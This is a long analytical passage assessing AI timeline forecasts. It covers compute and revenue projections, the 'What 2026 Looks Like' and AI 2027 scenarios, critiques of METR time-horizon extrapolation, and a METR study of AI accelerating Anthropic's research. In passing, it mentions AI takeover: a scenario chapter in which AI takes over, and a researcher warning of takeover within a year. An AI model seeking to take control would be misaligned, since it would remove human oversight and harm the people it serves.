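Reasoning models resolve a large part of this objection. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The model's own attempts become the new data. Using only this method, the Chinese company DeepSeek raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, from 15.6% to 71%. As Aschenbrenner predicted, a shortage of web text hasn't stalled progress.

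Kannegieter's point about Go still applies to work that nobody can check quickly, which includes some AI research. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, but finding out whether a research question was worth asking may take months.

Many researchers shared the doubt about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics and a fifth students, for its report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). Of those who answered the question, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They may have numbered fewer than 475, because respondents chose which topics to answer. For example, 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with physical bodies. Fortune (2025) reported the result alongside the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's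 chief AI scientist, that "just scaling up" language models would never reach human level.

This is evidence against the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, but weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner, who also thought that scaling up the same methods would run out of data. Someone who expected reinforcement learning to be the missing piece could have answered "unlikely" and still predicted AGI by 2027.

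Surveys that do ask for dates have other problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023. The answers also depend substantially on how the question is worded. Kannegieter cited a date after 2100 for the full automation of labor, which sounds like much the same event.

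### Money, power and chips

In a later chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner worked out what it would take to keep up the growth in computing power. He measured each cluster by the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match it. He projected that the largest would equal about 100,000 H100s in 2024, a million in 2026 and ten million in 2028. The largest in 2030 would equal 100 million, cost over $1 trillion and use more than a fifth of US electricity production.

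He thought all of this was possible. AI investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027 would be about 3% of US GDP, and British railway companies had invested a total of about 40% of a year's GDP in the 1840s. He proposed using natural gas for power. About 1,200 new wells could supply the 2030 cluster, and 40 rigs could drill them in under a year. He was less worried about chips, because AI used under 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. But he expected shortages of memory and of the packaging that connects it to the chips.

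Power did become the main constraint, and companies turned to gas. According to Dubach, Meta ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion, a data center it is building in Louisiana. But Aschenbrenner had assumed that such plants would take about two years to build, and waiting times for large turbines have since reached six years. This matters more for 2030 than for 2027, because he thought a cluster of $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI and the trillion-dollar one was mainly for what came afterward.

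By mid-2025, most of the inputs were close to his forecasts. Training Grok 3 had taken somewhat more computation than his trend required, while the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had probably taken somewhat less. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $320 billion that year, mostly in data centers, compared with the roughly $300 billion his trend implied for AI worldwide. The largest single clusters were behind his trend, with 100,000 to 150,000 chips instead of about 300,000.

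Computing power has since caught up with Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, more than the million he expected in 2026. Training computation has grown fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), faster than his estimate of 0.5. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 1.5 OOMs more computation than GPT-4's. But the next step looks slower, as Epoch expects Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, well short of the ten million Aschenbrenner expected that year.

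In mid-2025, OpenAI's revenue was about two months behind the trend Aschenbrenner had extrapolated. He had predicted that a big technology company would have $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026, by extending the growth in reports that OpenAI's revenue had doubled in six months, to $2 billion a year in February 2024. If it had kept doubling every six months, it would have reached about $12.7 billion a year by June 2025, but it was about $10 billion.

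Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in his forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported that his fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Readers have reason to be wary of his optimism, but they can check his claims about chips and power plants for themselves.

### Which line to extend

Good forecasts of spending and construction don't show that abilities will follow. Past data are compatible with many different futures, and a forecaster has to choose which trend to extrapolate. In 2024, extrapolating from exam scores suggested that expert-level AI would arrive within a few years, but models still made up facts after every increase in scale. Kannegieter pointed out that an AI researcher who builds on its own fabrications soon becomes useless, and that Aschenbrenner mentioned hallucination only once in 165 pages.

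Aschenbrenner's best reply is the record of people who bet against deep learning. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later. Kannegieter thought this record was selective, because it left out the problems that remained. But he wrote in August 2024 that language models "can't reason", and within a year they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular ability will arrive in 2027 or 2032.

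The charge of naive extrapolation is mostly unfair as a criticism of his forecasts of inputs, because he gave a cause for each trend and said roughly when it would end. It is fairer as a criticism of how he got from OOMs to the jobs AI could do. He argued that performance on practical tasks improves smoothly with scale, as loss does, and that seeing this was "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". But if someone chooses a graph because it is straight, the straight line is weak evidence about what comes next. And, as with loss, even a straight line doesn't show when a model could do a researcher's job.

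The second jump also differs in kind from the first. GPT-2 and its successors learned to write essays and answer exam questions from the many examples on the web. Aschenbrenner noted that the web has almost no complete records of a person's thinking during a month-long project, and that models would need a new kind of training to learn such work. Researchers can find out whether that training succeeds by testing models on long projects, but not by counting OOMs.

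## How the forecasts have fared

In August 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, an imaginary history of AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote the most plausible version of 2022 he could, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023, and so on. He expected real events to depart from the story quickly.

### The 2021 story

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", written more than a year before ChatGPT's release, predicted that companies would turn language models into fun but erratic chatbots in 2022. By 2024, the models would write notes to themselves, now called chain of thought, as they worked, but would easily get distracted. In 2025, developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before answering. In 2026, AI assistants would become useful for serious work. Most of this happened at about the time he predicted.

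Kokotajlo was wrong about propaganda. In his story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship split the internet into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. He also predicted that new chip factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. And he thought AI agents would come from training language models on games, starting in 2025 with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, but useful agents came from training on math, coding and web research.

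*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years.

| Grade | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

In the post's totals, 8 predictions are partly right and 6 are wrong, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, which is unsurprising because each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

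The grader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and had to decide what counted as a prediction. Some predictions, such as "The hype is building", were much easier to get right than others, such as the claim that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A reader pointed to Grok-2, trained that year with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The grader thought Kokotajlo had done better on technology than on society, and had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

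In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the story with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo took credit for foreseeing the steps from text predictors to chatbots, chain of thought and agents, but thought he had been lucky with the exact years. He accepted that he had "basically missed" on propaganda and had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He had also expected assistants to play video games with their users, but had not worked out how much processing the images would cost or how little extra revenue the feature would bring.

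The story stops before AGI, so this record supports Kokotajlo's account of the years before AGI more than his forecast of when it would arrive. When he wrote the story, his median was about 2029, and in his unfinished chapter for 2027, AI takes over. He later noticed that many readers who expected AGI to take 20 years or more had also found the published chapters, which cover 2022 to 2026, about right. The chapters' accuracy therefore does little to show whose timeline is right. Kokotajlo replied that those readers hadn't noticed how close the story's AI already was to speeding up AI research, and he asked them to name an ability it still lacked.

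### *AI 2027* and the time horizon

Kokotajlo and his co-authors used the same method for *AI 2027*, which they published in April 2025. In this scenario, an AI company fully automates coding in early 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. They considered this timeline plausible, but their median forecasts were later.

One of the two forecasting models behind the scenario's dates used METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. An AI model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. The model may finish in minutes a task that takes a person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and in the last part of that period about every four months.

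To turn this into a date, a forecaster needs a current horizon, a doubling time, and the horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder. The *AI 2027* forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months, and gave about a 40% probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. One of them put the required horizon at six weeks and another at ten years.

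A pseudonymous computational physicist read the code and worked out what that curve implies. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, wherever it starts and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. When someone cut the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026.

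The physicist then fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data, and they matched it about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters justified the shape mainly by arguing that a person needs fewer new skills to go from one-month projects to two-month ones than from one-day projects to two-day ones. The physicist doubted that this carried over to language models, which have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. In their reply, the forecasters agreed to fix several mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for them, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and challenged critics to produce a better model. They first wrote that the criticism wouldn't move their median much, then edited this to say that it might.

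The physicist was right about this model. The assumed shape did more to determine the early dates than METR's measurements did, and 11 data points were too few to show whether it was correct. The shape had less influence on the authors' preferred model, which used the time horizon for only part of the path to a superhuman coder and then added estimates, also mostly guesses, for each remaining gap.

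The data since then are hard to interpret, partly because the authors had published a graph that didn't match their model. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that reached the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph.

In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, Cole Wyeth objected to the whole use of METR's trend. METR extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. Wyeth thought important new ideas took at least that long, and perhaps as long as a PhD, which suggested human-level AI between the mid-2030s and 2040. Arguing for an earlier date meant assuming that AI would speed up AI research, which went beyond extrapolating the trend. Wyeth considered that argument circular, because faster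 trial and error helps only if trial and error leads to AGI.

The *AI 2027* team replied that they had nearly finished the scenario before METR published its trend. One of them had found the graph slightly reassuring, and his median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028, mostly for other reasons. In 2026 Wyeth added a note to the top of the post: "It looks like I was wrong!" The note doesn't give a reason. In the original discussion, Wyeth had said new insights produced by language models would be the most persuasive evidence.

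By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had stopped relying on the time horizon alone. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* said that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

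This avoids the infinite curve, but the inputs are still uncertain. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in a survey.

### Later, then earlier

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared events directly with *AI 2027* and estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, and the August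 update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

Their forecasts moved later in 2025 and then earlier again.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

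The change in the last row is larger than it looks, because the Superhuman AI Researcher is a more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder.

Revising a forecast often isn't necessarily a fault. A forecaster whose dates always move in the same direction should have anticipated the next change, but these dates moved both earlier and later. The forecasters also published their reasons. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR had revised its measurements, new models had continued to follow the faster trend, and Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

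Another of the reasons looks less solid. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years, but he cut that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The requirement is supposed to describe a future system, so it is odd to cut it by two thirds because of one good model.

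The move in November was much larger. In August, Lifland had given the Automated Coder only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. If he had also given the Superhuman AI Researcher 10% by the end of that year, which is probably generous, moving to even odds would require evidence nine times as likely if the early date was right as if it was wrong. The forecasters named METR's investigation of Anthropic as their biggest single reason, so the case for the move depends heavily on how strong that evidence is.

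### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computation, staffing and model test scores, including those of unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI ability.

Scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though overall METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4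 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep that evidence from helping competitors. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

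The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses these numbers to put the speedup due to AI at 1.7. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, and adding 80% of that increase (0.72) to 1 gives the same figure. With METR's estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, the speedup due to AI would be only about 1.3.

A speedup of 1.7 would put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*, after a year in which most measures had run behind it. The group's own model had also failed to predict a speedup that large. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of one by November at under 4%. When the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 made that date later. Simpler extrapolations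 gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several start from the same speedup at one company, and two others use Anthropic's reports on its own work. The forecasters also hadn't worked out why their model had failed, so a version that keeps only the runs that match the unexpected result is a weak check. Moving the dates earlier was reasonable, but the size of the November move depends heavily on one partly secret report.

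In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains why doubling overall progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. If AI speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth in training computation, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation is fixed, the work has to speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so her rough estimate is that the work would have to go ten times as fast.

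Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold. This fits Cotra's estimate but is weak support for it, since people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted Anthropic's earlier surveys for this reason, citing a METR study in which software engineers had greatly overestimated their gains. Cotra's main point is that if better AI speeds up the work that produces better AI, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

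### Faster research without automated researchers

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method, like the one behind those models, can speed up progress for a while even if AI isn't doing the research and no feedback loop has started.

In an October 2026 test, Epoch AI examined whether AI could do a larger part of the research itself. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

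This result is compatible with METR's. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at a company where people still choose the problems and direct the work. AI can speed up those people a great deal without being able to replace them, which the Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do. Predicting that milestone by extending the speedup means assuming that the ability to invent methods will improve along with other abilities, and Epoch's test suggests that this ability was still far behind in the autumn of 2026. A single test of two models can't show how fast the gap is closing.

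In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR's findings didn't surprise him, and he thought the people they did surprise had ignored what the companies had been reporting for months. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Mowshowitz conceded that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in speed, but he thought the unreleased models ruled that out.

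Others also revised their views because of the investigation. In the following weeks, Christiano warned of a possible takeover within a year, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thought the general move toward earlier dates was right, but worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He pointed out that with exponential growth, a small error in the rate can move the date a long way. If nobody slows AI development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028.
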